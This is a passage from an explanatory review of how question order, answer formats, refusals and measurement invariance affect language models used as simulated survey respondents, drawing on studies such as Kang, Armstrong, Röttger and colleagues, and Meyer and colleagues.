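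Data that satisfy the equality therefore can't be used to tell which process produced them. Wang and colleagues ruled out one version of the repetition account for people. That version predicts larger order effects where the two ratings are further apart, but they found almost no relationship (a correlation of 0.04).

The equality fails if respondents repeat one answer more readily than the other. If they repeat "yes" 30 percent of the time and "no" 10 percent, the same u and v give q = 0.04. The test would therefore detect acquiescence that carries over from one question to the next.

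### Kang's test on a small model

Kang put 18 pairs of questions to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an instruction-tuned model with 4 billion parameters. Ten pairs came from older surveys, including the one about Clinton and Gore. Three were copies of older pairs with the names changed, for example to Tony Blair and Gordon Brown, to check whether the model had memorised the originals. The other five were new, including one about whether each of two job candidates should get an interview.

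For each pair of questions, Kang reads the first-token probabilities of the two answers to the first question. Kang then writes each answer into the conversation as the model's own reply and asks the second question. Multiplying the probabilities of the first and second answers gives the probability of each of the four combinations. For example, if yes to the first question has a probability of 0.9, and no to the second has a probability of 0.2 after that yes, the combination has a probability of 0.18. Kang repeats the procedure with the questions in reverse order. For the 13 pairs with lettered options, Kang also swaps the letters and averages the results from the two labellings.

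The equality held to within 0.02 for 5 pairs and failed for 13. The failures do not establish that the model handles a sequence of questions unlike people, because 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated, meaning that in more than half of the measured positions the model put over 99 percent of the probability on one option. When Kang told the model to answer as an average American adult in the year of the survey, 7 of the 8 pairs with a known year were still saturated.

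When a model is nearly certain of every answer, the chance that its two answers differ is close to 0 or 1 in each order. A model that answers "no" to everything satisfies the equality trivially. If reversing the questions flips one of a model's answers, q becomes 1 or −1, the largest values possible. A survey sample can produce small departures such as 0.004 because reversing the order changes only some people's answers, but a single nearly certain respondent can hardly do so.

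Swapping the letters changed the verdict for 4 of the 13 lettered pairs. For the Clinton and Gore pair, q was −0.56 with one labelling and +0.92 with the other, so the average of +0.18 is far from both values.

Another pair satisfied the equality even though changing the order shifted the share of "yes" answers by 39 points on each question. In one order, the model answered yes to both questions with probability 0.39 and no to both with probability 0.61. In the other order, it always answered no to both. The two answers never differed in either order, so q was zero. The pattern looks like an extreme version of people moving between trusting both politicians and trusting neither, but most of the shift occurred under only one of the two labellings.

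First-token methods discard any probability outside the answer labels, but that can't explain these results, because the two labels held practically all the probability. Kang also sampled written answers for a few pairs, and they agreed with the label probabilities. The probabilities describe the model's output accurately, but that output is too one-sided for the test.

The test therefore does not settle whether earlier questions affect the model as they affect people. The model's failures could come from saturation and labels as easily as from the way it uses earlier answers, and its successes are no more informative. Kang had no tables of people's joint answers to compare with the model's, and tested only one small model.

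Even a better-behaved model would be hard to compare with people here, because the human equality describes populations, in which each person answers in only one order. Kang proves that if every individual satisfied the equality, a population would too, as long as both orders had the same mix of people. But a population can also satisfy it when individuals don't, because individual violations in opposite directions can cancel. One model answering in both orders is more like a single person with no memory of the first attempt, and nobody knows whether such a person would satisfy the equality.

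### How one answer changes the next

An earlier question could affect a later answer by raising a subject or through the answer the respondent gave. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, isolates the effect of the answer. The study covers 22 open-weight models (ones that anyone can download and inspect) with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Three are base models and 19 are instruction-tuned.

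Armstrong wrote six yes/no questions for each of 120 subjects, such as chess, tomatoes, penguins and politicians. The questions about chess include whether it is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. The six questions form 30 ordered pairs per subject, or 3,600 pairs in total. In the main prompt, Armstrong told the model to answer as a randomly selected adult in a short opinion survey. Armstrong then wrote "Yes" or "No" into the conversation as the model's answer to the first question and measured its answer to the second.

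The measure is a shift in log-odds, where the log-odds of "yes" are the natural logarithm of its probability divided by that of "no":

shift = log-odds of "yes" after "Yes" − log-odds of "yes" after "No"

A positive shift means the second answer moved toward the first. If the probability of a yes to the second question is 0.8 after a first answer of "Yes" and 0.5 after "No", the shift is ln(4) − ln(1), or about 1.4.

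The table gives some of the results. The second column is the share of pairs with a positive shift, and the third is the average change in the probability of "yes", regardless of direction.

| Model | Positive shifts (%) | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 93 | 15 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 48 | 9 |
| Qwen3 4B, base | 74 | 7 |
| Qwen3 4B, instruction-tuned | 52 | 17 |
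| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 12 | 17 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, instruction-tuned | 100 | 71 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 36 | 6 |

Earlier answers clearly affect models' later ones, but the direction varies by model. The smallest Qwen3 model always moved toward its first answer, while the model Kang tested, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, usually moved away from it. Armstrong compared base and instruction-tuned versions in three model families, and the tuned versions had fewer positive shifts in all three.

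Changing the prompt can also reverse the direction of the effect. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 moved toward its first answer on 12 percent of pairs when prompted as a survey respondent, but on 81 percent when the prompt called it a helpful assistant. This may help explain why Kang's results for the same model changed so much under a persona prompt, where q for one pair went from −0.01 to −1.00. The connection is a guess, though, because the two studies use different questions and prompts.

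A shift in log-odds that greatly changes an undecided model's answers can change a nearly certain model's percentages by less than a point, as with the pull that Huang measured in yes/no questions. On about two-thirds of the pairs that Armstrong evaluated, the instruction-tuned models were at least 99 percent certain of their answer to the second question when asked it alone, so this saturation is not limited to the model Kang chose.

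Armstrong also looked for the source of the effect inside the models. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, which its layers update in turn. Subtracting the list for a "No" answer from the list for a "Yes" answer gives a direction in the space of possible lists. Armstrong calculated this direction for each question, then averaged across questions to get one direction per model.

Replacing each list's component along the shared direction with its average value left at most 17 percent of the shift in any model. Doing the same with a random direction left 75 to 106 percent in the instruction-tuned models. So the effect depends largely on something that "yes" answers have in common, whether they are about tomatoes or politicians.

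The more similar the two questions' individual directions were, the more the second answer tended to move toward the first, with rank correlations between 0.43 and 0.85 depending on the model. The correlations fell but did not disappear when Armstrong controlled for how similar the questions' texts were.

Armstrong concludes that the shared direction carries part of a model's general disposition to say yes or no, as well as a memory of the previous answer. In three of the 19 instruction-tuned models, removing the direction flipped more than a fifth of the answers to questions asked alone, even with an adjustment that limits damage to the model's general abilities.

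Researchers couldn't copy this design exactly with people, because they can't assign a person's first answer. People who call chess a sport already differ in their views from people who don't, so a difference in their next answers is partly a difference of opinion. The design also can't detect any effect of merely raising a subject, because it compares responses after "Yes" and "No" to the same first question. In the Gallup poll, being asked about Clinton may have changed how people judged Gore regardless of what they said about Clinton. Armstrong makes no comparison with people and leaves the consequences for simulated surveys open.

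### One prompt or several

Studies that use models as stand-ins for respondents often put many questions into one prompt. In earlier experiments, models gave more socially desirable answers to personality items asked in batches than to items asked alone, but those experiments mostly did not give the model a real respondent's profile. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, based their prompts on the profiles of 263 Lithuanian employees who had filled in a 68-item online survey in 2020 about change at work, engagement and performance.

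The researchers tested 37 models. In the main experiment, each model received the profile of a real employee, including age, role and the size of the organisation, and answered all 68 items in one request. In a side experiment with five models and 30 profiles, they split the items into three or twelve requests. Every request repeated the profile but not the earlier items or answers.

Splitting the questionnaire across three calls shifted the models' subscale scores by an average of 0.24 to 0.35 standardised units, depending on the model. With twelve calls, the shift reached 1.26 for Llama 4 Maverick. Rerunning an unchanged questionnaire with 100 profiles shifted scores by about 0.09, and chance would cause somewhat larger shifts with 30 profiles.

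Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė see the shifts as a loss of consistency and therefore prefer the single call. They describe the version with twelve calls as the closest to a series of short web pages, but a person on the eighth page remembers the first seven, while the model answers the eighth call without access to the earlier ones. A single call, however, shows the model all later items before it answers the first. Neither version reproduces what the employees experienced, and a shift between the two doesn't indicate which version's answers are closer to the employees'.

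Earlier answers might make the single-call results too uniform. By a common statistical criterion, 33 percent of the pairs of related subscales were indistinguishable in the employees' answers, compared with an average of 67 percent in the models' answers. The researchers suggest that a model may start rating positive statements with one number, such as 4, early in the reply and then repeat it. They call this a hypothesis because they calculated these statistics only for the single-call version.

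They also compared Lithuanian and English versions of the questionnaire, using the same 30 profiles. The average answer to an item differed by 0.26 scale points between languages, compared with 0.05 between repeated runs in the same language. The difference between languages varied by model, from 0.13 points for GPT-5.4-mini to 0.80 for a version of Grok 4.1. The models still ranked the items similarly in both languages, with an average correlation of 0.89. Translating a questionnaire is therefore another change of instrument that affects models' answers. No employees answered in English, so the study can't show whether people would react the same way.

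### Did the order cause the error?

An order effect matters less if a model's error remains after the order changes. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (Kim and Cho, 2026) compared two models with the Korea Media Panel Survey, whose interviewers visit thousands of households every year. Gemini 3.5 Flash and EXAONE, a Korean model, each answered as about 8,000 invented people. The questions asked whether they used services such as YouTube, messaging apps and generative AI, and what they thought of new technology. On the yes/no questions about service use, the models' percentages differed from the survey's by 14 to 19 points on average.

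In the main experiment, every invented person answered the whole questionnaire in one call and in the same order. The questions covered generative AI first, then attitudes to technology, and then media use. Human respondents had been asked the same questions at other points in a much longer interview. Kim and Cho therefore suspected the order might have affected the answers, and reran the questionnaire in random order.

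Kim and Cho also examined why Gemini underestimated the number of people who use short-form video. The underestimate persisted when the questions were put in random order, but it changed with how the question framed short-form video, so for this item the wording is a better explanation than the fixed order. Randomising doesn't remove the effect of earlier questions, because each answer still follows others in the same reply. It only prevents the same questions from always coming first. They ran both checks on Gemini alone, so the finding doesn't cover EXAONE.

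The sequence also differed in a way that random order can't fix. The Korean interviewers asked about YouTube and short-form video only if a person used video streaming. The models received these questions regardless, and Kim and Cho later discarded the answers of simulated people who had said they didn't stream. For the 2024 questions, this removed 2,779 people simulated with Gemini and 1,305 simulated with EXAONE. This applies the same filter to both groups, but the follow-up questions were already in the prompt when the model answered the question about streaming. A model could, for example, be more likely to say yes because a question about YouTube comes later.

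### The same two orders for people and models

*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. It used a survey experiment in which 843 Americans had each rated their support for an affordable housing project on a four-point scale, once with the project 2 miles from home and once with it an eighth of a mile away, in random order. Eight open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered the same questions in both orders, with 720 planned sessions per model. The persona prompts specified a party and whether the person rented, had a mortgage or owned a home outright.

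Moving the project closer reduced people's support by 0.465 points on average, and by 0.285 points more among owners than among renters. Qwen 2.5 14B came closest to this owner-renter difference, at 0.242. It was also the only model to meet the standard the researchers had set in advance for calling a model equivalent to people, which required the whole 90 percent interval for the gap between the model and people to lie within 0.20 points of zero.

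That match depended on averaging the two orders. Qwen's owner–renter difference changed by 0.367 points between them. Because the sessions were split equally between the orders, the difference must have been about 0.06 points with the near project first and about 0.43 with the far project first, and neither is close to the human result. Among people, the order changed the difference by 0.036 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

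Averaging over both question orders can also hide an effect completely. On average, Qwen 2.5 7B's support for the near and far projects differed by only 0.03 points. But this difference changed by about 0.9 points between the two orders, so the model must have supported the near project almost half a point more than the far one in one order, and about 0.4 points less in the other.

Cai and colleagues warn against concluding that these models are more sensitive to order than people, although they appear to be. The study tested for an order effect within each group but did not directly test the difference between people and models. A significant shift in a model and a non-significant one in people don't establish that the two shifts differ. The models' answers also vary much less within each group of personas than people's do, which makes smaller shifts easier to detect. For Qwen 2.5 14B, the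 variance in a typical group was about a tenth of the human figure.

The published interval for people rules out a shift in the owner–renter difference larger than about 0.24 points in either direction. Gemma 3 12B (0.10) and Mistral 7B (0.16) shifted less than this, so people could be equally sensitive. Qwen 2.5 14B's shift of 0.367 lies outside the interval, which suggests that it is more sensitive than people, though a formal test would have to confirm this.

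Cai and colleagues also varied what came before the housing questions. When they added the original survey's ten opening questions and a block on affordable housing, the effect of distance on Qwen 2.5 14B's support changed by 0.289 points. For Mistral 7B, only 171 of the 720 planned sessions in this experiment produced complete answers. Only Democratic profiles had complete answers under all four versions of the preceding text, so the researchers couldn't estimate how earlier questions affected the model's answers as a Republican or an independent.

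## What changes when a model may answer freely or decline?

After the 2008 US presidential election, Pew Research Center asked voters which issue had mattered most in their choice of candidate. Some respondents heard five possible answers but could still name another, while the rest had to answer in their own words. Among those who heard the list, 58 percent chose the economy, compared with 35 percent of those who did not. Only 8 percent of those who heard the list named an issue that wasn't on it, compared with 43 percent of those who answered in their own words.

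Both figures are valid, but the open version is closer to a measure of what comes to mind first, and the closed version is closer to a ranking of five issues. A list reminds people of issues they care about but hadn't thought of, and it also hints at the kind of answer the pollster wants. Most archived human answers are choices from a list, so comparing them with a model's free answers introduces the same difference.

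Offering a "don't know" option can sharply reduce how many people give an opinion. In the late 1970s, Schuman and Presser asked Americans about the Agricultural Trade Act, an obscure bill that hardly anyone could have heard of. About 30 percent gave an opinion when asked directly, but only about 10 percent did when the interviewer first asked whether they had one. So about two-thirds of the opinions in the first version appeared only because the question gave people no easy way to decline.

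People also skip open questions more often than closed ones, both by phone and online, according to Pew Research Center. On Pew's own panel, the share who leave an open question unanswered ranges from 3 percent to just over 50 percent (Pew Research Center, *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates*). The share also differs between demographic groups (Pew Research Center, *Nonresponse rates on open-ended survey questions vary by demographic group, other factors*, 2023). Removing the list of answer options therefore changes who is represented as well as what they answer.

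Researchers who simulate people with language models have mostly kept the fixed list of answer options. *Too Open for Opinion?* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 such studies, of which 11 included some free text and only 4 relied mainly on it.

### The Political Compass Test, with and without an order to choose

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire with 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents can strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, with no neutral option. The website then places them on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian.

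In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 earlier studies that had given the Political Compass Test to language models. Ten of them used forced-choice prompts, meant to make the model pick exactly one of the four options. Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the statements and the options without any such instruction, then with four versions of it. Two versions only told the model to pick an option or to answer with nothing but the label. The other two added that the user would otherwise lose their job, or lose their job and their grandmother.

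The table shows how often some of the models gave a valid answer, meaning one that picked a single option.

| Model | Valid answers, no instruction (%) | With an instruction to choose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, two versions | 0 | Few or none |
| GPT-3.5, two versions | 0 and 2 | At least 81 percent |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.5 | More with plain instructions, but hardly any with threats |
| Llama 2 13B | 45 | The same pattern |
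| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 76 | 100 percent |

All 12 earlier studies had tested some version of GPT-3.5, which almost never picked an option unless the prompt required it to. Röttger and colleagues argue that answers a model gives only when required to choose are poor evidence of its political views.

Telling the model to choose has some merit because it keeps the instrument the same for both groups, since people who take the test can't choose a neutral option either. But a person who dislikes all four options can close the page and never appear in the results, and a model forced to choose has no equivalent way to drop out.

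The team then reworded the opening question in ten ways, for example by asking for the model's "view" rather than its "opinion", and tested the two models that had produced the most valid answers, Mistral 7B v0.1 and one version of GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 23 of the 62 statements depending on the wording, and Mistral did so on 14. Across the wordings, each model's two most distant results were about 3 points apart on axes that run from −10 to 10.

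Röttger and colleagues point out that this is more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. But the website placed those two candidates fairly close together. Both models also stayed in the left-libertarian quarter under every wording, so their general area on the test was more stable than their exact position.

### Essays instead of options

In the last experiment, the team removed the answer options and asked the same two models to write about each statement, for example in a blog post or an opinion piece. GPT-4 then classified each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. Its classifications matched those of human annotators on 99 to 100 percent of 200 sampled texts.

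GPT-3.5 reversed its position on 19 of the 62 statements and Mistral on 23. In each case, the model agreed under most wordings of the multiple-choice question but disagreed in most of the essays. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any statement.

Both formats in this experiment pressed the model to take a side. The essay prompts included an instruction to take a clear stance, and the multiple-choice prompts included the threat about the user's job. The formats differed in the list of options and the kind of text, so the experiment doesn't compare a forced format with a free one.

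The one-way pattern also casts doubt on the team's reading of the political direction. About two-thirds of GPT-3.5's changes on the economic axis went from left to right, and 85 percent of its changes on the social axis went from authoritarian to libertarian. The figures for Mistral were 70 and 69 percent. When every change is from agreement to disagreement, a model can move right only on statements where agreeing counts as left. A tendency to agree with listed statements, or to argue against them in essays, would produce such a shift without any change in political leaning. Distinguishing this tendency from a political change would require equal numbers of statements worded in each direction, at least among those where the model's answer changed.

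The essays varied somewhat less across wordings than the multiple-choice answers did. Mistral contradicted itself on 10 statements and GPT-3.5 on 13. Röttger and colleagues caution that this might be because the models disagreed with most statements in this format, which leaves fewer opportunities for contradictions.

### When the first token and the written answer disagree

A model that starts its reply with "As an AI" has not picked an option, but a researcher who renormalises the first-token probabilities over "A" and "B" still gets a percentage for each.

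In *My Answer is C* (2024), Wang and colleagues compared the label with the highest first-token probability to the option the model went on to write. The two disagreed more than 60 percent of the time in the worst cases. The mismatch affected estimates of both how often models refuse and which options they choose, especially on sensitive topics, where refusals are more likely. First-token answers also depended more on the prompt's format and favored certain labels more strongly than written answers did.

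The follow-up *Look at the Text* (2024) reports that written answers also changed less than first-token answers when the prompt changed. The two methods were about equally stable only for Mistral, whose first tokens usually matched its text.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured label preferences from first-token probabilities, so some of the instability they found may come from that method and not appear in the answers a user would see. But the models that Rupprecht and colleagues tested wrote out their choices and still favoured the last option. First-token probabilities and written answers can also agree, as they did in Kang's checks on a small Qwen model.

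### Which way of recording answers comes closest to people?

Ahnert and colleagues tested alternatives to the first token against real respondents in four surveys. Three asked about vote choice, in the United States in 2016 and in Germany in 2017 and 2025. The fourth was a 2021 Pew survey, from which they took seven questions on social change. Most of the models' training data predates the 2025 German survey, so the models are unlikely to have memorised its results.

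Besides scoring individuals' answers from 0 to 1, they measured the distance between the simulated and real answers of groups, such as women or people from one state. For vote choice, this distance is the share of a group's simulated answers that would have to move to another option to match the real split, so 0.30 means that 30 percent would have to move.

The table compares five methods with first-token probabilities, holding the model and the answer scale constant. A positive number is an improvement for individuals and a negative one for groups, where it means the distance became smaller.

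| Method | Individuals, US 2016 | Individuals, Germany 2025 | Groups, US 2016 | Groups, Germany 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities after a fixed opening, "My answer is" | +0.01 | +0.06 | +0.05 | −0.20 |
| One valid option and nothing else | +0.15 | +0.22 | +0.05 | −0.29 |
| Reasoning, then one option | +0.14 | +0.20 | +0.06 | −0.31 |
| A stated probability for every option | +0.12 | +0.22 | −0.03 | −0.30 |
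| Free text, which the model then classifies | +0.13 | +0.18 | +0.07 | −0.31 |

Restricting the model to valid options gave the best predictions of individual vote choice in all three surveys. On Pew's attitude questions, having the model reason before answering did better, with a gain of 0.05. Having the model state a probability for every option was the only method that matched the real groups more closely than first-token probabilities in all four surveys, although the improvement for the US in 2016 could be due to chance.

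A likely reason is that single choices hide uncertainty. Suppose each of a group's 100 members has a 60 percent chance of voting for candidate A. A model that picks the likelier candidate for each person predicts 100 votes for A, but a model that assigns each person a 60 percent probability correctly predicts about 60. Those probabilities don't help predict which 40 or so people will vote for someone else.

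Having a model write free text and then classify it worked no better overall than having it choose an option directly, and took far more computation. Two models trained to reason before answering did not consistently match people better with reasoning switched on, and sometimes matched them worse.

Free text made answers steadier. The team changed the order of the options and whether the options were lettered, then measured agreement between the resulting answers on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement was 0.76 with classified free text, 0.74 with a bare option and only 0.27 with first-token probabilities.

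These results support forced formats only for predicting how people fill in a closed questionnaire. The model was prompted to act as a political scientist predicting someone's answer, so a reply about having no personal opinions would have been irrelevant. The results don't show that the same format reveals what a model would say about politics when it isn't predicting someone's answer.

### Turning free text into a number

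GPT-4 classified the political essays almost perfectly, but the prompts for those essays had required a clear stance, and subtler judgements are much harder.

*AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) gave models statements from 15 questionnaires on authoritarian attitudes, once with a fixed scale and once with room to reason in writing. Three other models then judged the written answers, and an answer counted as authoritarian only if all three classified it that way. Using human annotations as the reference, the judges found only 38 percent of the authoritarian answers and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the others.

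A researcher who knows these error rates can correct for them:

true share = (observed share − 0.03) / (0.38 − 0.03)

If the judges flag 10 percent of the answers, the corrected share is 0.07 / 0.35, or 20 percent. The correction also magnifies uncertainty, because each additional percentage point in the observed share adds almost 3 points to the corrected one. An open question can therefore give a less distorted but much less precise answer. For Mistral Large, the estimate was 20 percent, with an interval from 8.5 to 42.2 percent.

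### Do models hold the same positions in both formats?

Studies seem to disagree about how much the answer format changes the values a model expresses. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) describes large models as relatively consistent between multiple-choice and written answers. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Kabir and colleagues in which cultural alignment, the match between a model's answers and those of a given culture, became stronger without the closed options. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) found almost no relationship between the values that models expressed in a questionnaire and in free text, with a median rank correlation of 0.037 over 14 model configurations.

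Most of the conflict with STONIC comes from differences in the task. The questionnaire contains 40 short portraits of people, while in the free text the models respond to situations such as everyday dilemmas and decisions about deploying AI. Chetvergov and colleagues ranked ten basic values, such as security and benevolence, by how strongly each appeared, and correlated the rankings. A low correlation could mean that the models express different values when they write freely, or that a dilemma about a friend's money brings up different values than a portrait does.

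In a better comparison from the same study, models rated proposed responses to each situation, chose between pairs of them, and wrote their own response. With the situations held constant, the median correlation was 0.43 between ratings and free text, 0.50 between choices and free text, and 0.73 between ratings and choices. Matching the situations therefore removes much, but not all, of the gap.

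In one of the situations, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response that offered support and financial advice. When it had to choose between pairs of responses, a different one won all eight comparisons. When it wrote its own reply, it concentrated on legal options, safety and regaining control, which none of the options had done. Similarly, when voters answered freely, 43 percent named an issue that was not on Pew's list of five.

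The correlation of 0.43 is uncertain. The program that scored the free text found no values in almost half the answers, and three human annotators agreed only moderately about which values a text contained. No configuration had enough scorable text in all four sets of situations to meet the standard that Chetvergov and colleagues set in advance, so they treat the correlations as exploratory.

However, the models' own answers were not arbitrary. When the team later asked a model to choose between its own earlier answer and the prepared responses, all 17 configurations with enough data clearly preferred their own. The median preference was 0.79 on a scale from −1 (never choosing the model's own answer) to 1 (always choosing it, regardless of option order). This stable preference might be for familiar wording rather than for the values in the text.

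Moore and colleagues made a much coarser comparison, based on which side of a question a model took. GPT-4 wrote most of their more than 8,000 questions to have a supporting and an opposing answer, and another model judged which side each written reply was on. A model could support euthanasia in both formats but appeal to personal freedom in one and compassion in the other. Moore and colleagues would count those answers as consistent, although a ranking of the model's values could differ a lot between the formats.

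Their result is harder to reconcile with the reversals on the Political Compass Test, because both studies compare positions on the same question. Averaging may explain some of the difference. On the measure that Moore and colleagues use, a complete switch from support to opposition scores about 0.46, so a model that switched completely on one question in three and never changed on the rest would average about 0.15. Their human participants averaged 0.29 across related questions on the same topic. That figure measures a different kind of consistency, but the comparison shows that a model can look fairly steady on average and still reverse its position on a third of the questions.

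Moore and colleagues also tested different models, mainly ones with at least 34 billion parameters, whereas the reversals come from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and GPT-3.5. They asked direct questions instead of requesting blog posts. Nobody has varied the model, the genre and the list of options separately, so we can't tell how much each contributes to the difference in results.

The result that Didenko and colleagues attribute to Kabir doesn't contradict either side. A model's answers can change when the answer options are removed, and the new answers can match a particular culture better. Didenko and colleagues take this as a sign that closed options shrink the differences, but the closer match might also come from the method used to convert the text into scores.

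None of these studies asked people questions in both formats. The 165 people in Moore and colleagues' study answered only closed questions, partly because it is hard to find participants willing to write long answers. The list of answers mattered so much in Pew's experiment that it would be unfair to judge models as if people's answers agreed perfectly between formats.

### What does a refusal mean?

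Röttger and colleagues read 100 of the replies that did not pick an option on the Political Compass Test. The model said it could not express an opinion in 95 of them, but it declined to give any answer in only 6. It gave arguments for both sides in 63 and for just one side in 22.

A reader could identify a position in each of the 22 one-sided replies, and counting them as refusals discards that information. The 63 balanced replies are harder to classify. They are invalid on a test without a neutral option, but they would be ordinary answers on a survey that lists "Depends on the situation", as one GlobalOpinionQA question did. Didenko and colleagues mention a similar check of GPT-4 on cultural dilemmas, in which five of six free replies favoured neither side. In cases like these, the model has answered the question, but the instrument has no option that matches the answer.

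Survey researchers distinguish between respondents who have no opinion, those who don't want to reveal one and those who don't bother to write an answer. None of these explanations applies easily to a model. Its stock disclaimer about being an AI most likely comes from training, in which developers can reward replies that avoid taking sides. The frequency of such replies then reflects a developer's policy on political topics, and it can change from one version of a model to the next. The rates that Röttger and colleagues measured in January 2024 therefore cannot be used to estimate how often current models decline.

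The effect of pressure fits this explanation. GPT-3.5 went from almost no valid answers to at least 81 percent after the team added a sentence or two to the prompt, and the added text contained no new information about taxes or religion. But the same argument applies to people. Americans gave opinions about the Agricultural Trade Act when the question didn't ask whether they had one, though this omission gave them no information about the bill. For both people and models, an answer that appears only under pressure is weak evidence that they already held the view.

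A listed "don't know" option may not capture a model's tendency to decline. When Rupprecht and colleagues removed that option, the larger models' answers barely changed. When Röttger and colleagues let models answer freely, most of the models declined to choose most of the time. The two teams used different models and questions, so this isn't a direct comparison. Still, a model that rarely selects "don't know" from a list may decline to take a position when it answers in its own words.

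### What happens when refusals drop out

Suppose that 100 people respond to a statement, and 48 agree, 32 disagree and 20 say they don't know. A model produces 100 replies to the same statement, of which 9 agree, 3 disagree and 88 decline. When all replies are counted, the model's rate of agreement is 39 percentage points lower than people's. If the researcher counts only the replies that agree or disagree, the rate is 60 percent for people and 75 percent for the model, whose figure is now based on 12 replies. The model's rate is then 15 points higher than people's.

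Dropping refusals also changes which questions count. Without an instruction to choose, Llama 2 7B gave valid answers to 4 of the 62 Political Compass statements and Mistral 7B v0.1 to 47. Scoring each model only on its valid answers would compare them on different sets of statements. The 4 that Llama answered are unlikely to be a fair sample, because models tend to decline on sensitive topics. Moore and colleagues found that models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics than on controversial ones, so leaving out declined questions would probably make a model look more consistent than it is.

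The alternatives also have drawbacks. For individuals, Ahnert and colleagues counted invalid answers as wrong, which penalises a method as much for failing to produce an option as for producing the wrong one. For groups, they left out any simulation with more than 10 percent invalid answers, so a method that often failed could still score well on the remaining runs. Coding a refusal as the middle of the scale would be worse in the example above, because it would record moderate views for a model that mostly declined to answer.

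Chetvergov and colleagues did not fill in missing answers, and they reported a result only where at least 80 percent of the answers in each set of situations were usable. They therefore could not test whether ratings predict choices for 18 of their 35 configurations. Base models in particular often failed to follow the answer format, and all ten configurations that passed every check were instruction-tuned.

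## Do questionnaire scores measure the same thing in people and in models?

A personality questionnaire uses answers to many statements to estimate a trait that nobody can observe directly, whereas a poll question about gun laws is of interest for its own sake. For example, psychologists treat a person's total score on statements about liking parties and talking to strangers as a measure of extraversion because they have checked, on large human samples, that such answers correlate with one another and relate to how people behave. A model can fill in the same form and get the same total, but that total measures extraversion in the model only if the model's answers relate to the trait in the same way people's answers do.

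### When two groups' scores can be compared

Psychologists describe that relationship with a simple factor model. For each item,

answer = intercept + loading × trait + noise

The loading is how much the answer rises when the trait rises by one point. The intercept is the part of the answer that doesn't depend on the trait, so it is higher for statements that are easy to agree with. The noise is everything else that affects the answer.

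Suppose that the item "I feel comfortable around people" has an intercept of 1 and a loading of 0.7 for people. Someone with an extraversion of 3 then answers 3.1 on average. If the item has the same loading for models but an intercept of 1.6, a model with the same extraversion answers 3.7 on average and looks more extraverted than it is. If the loading for models is only 0.2, a two-point rise in extraversion raises the average answer by 0.4 instead of 1.4.

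*Measurement invariance* means that a questionnaire relates to the trait it measures in the same way in every group. Full invariance requires that two respondents with the same level of the trait have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Researchers usually test invariance in steps, each adding a requirement that, if met, permits more comparisons between groups.

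| Equal in both groups | Usual name | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Which items belong to which trait | Configural | Whether the same traits appear at all |
| Also the loadings | Metric | How traits relate to each other or to age, income and so on |
| Also the intercepts | Scalar | Average trait levels |
| Also the amount of noise | Strict | The spread and reliability of the raw scores |

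Scalar invariance is required to claim that a model is more agreeable than the average person, because that claim compares trait levels. Metric invariance is enough to test whether extraversion and life satisfaction are as closely linked in simulated people as in real ones.

Estimating a factor loading requires respondents whose answers differ, but a single model's answers barely vary between runs. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the same answer to most items on every run, even at settings that allow random variation. Researchers therefore have to create a population, either by treating each of many models as one respondent or by giving one model many personas. A questionnaire could be valid for one of these populations but not the other.

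### Agreeing with opposite statements

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) ran the largest test of the first kind in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They gave a 300-item Big Five inventory to 56 instruction-tuned models and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. The models received each item in a new chat, with the same wording people had seen, and gave their most likely answer on a scale from 1 to 5.

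The test relies on reverse-keyed items. In the neuroticism scale, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed, because agreement indicates more neuroticism, while "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. A neurotic respondent should agree with the first and disagree with the second. A respondent who simply prefers high numbers will agree with both. Meyer and colleagues put the two tendencies into one equation:

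answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait, and b is the respondent's response bias. The sign k is +1 for forward-keyed items and −1 for reverse-keyed ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, m is 3, so a respondent's average answers are

forward-keyed items: θ + b

reverse-keyed items: 6 − θ + b

The trait θ moves the forward and reverse averages in opposite directions, while the bias b moves both in the same direction. Across respondents, the covariance of the two averages is therefore the variance of b minus the variance of θ. The correlation is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait and positive if they differ mainly in bias.

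| Trait | Correlation in people | Correlation in models |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 |

Five of the models gave the same number to every item. Without them, the correlations for models are still between +0.55 and +0.74.

The share of the variation that comes from bias is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation. For neuroticism, that share is 9 percent between people and 84 percent between models. Across the five traits, it ranges from 9 to 16 percent between people and from 81 to 90 percent between models.

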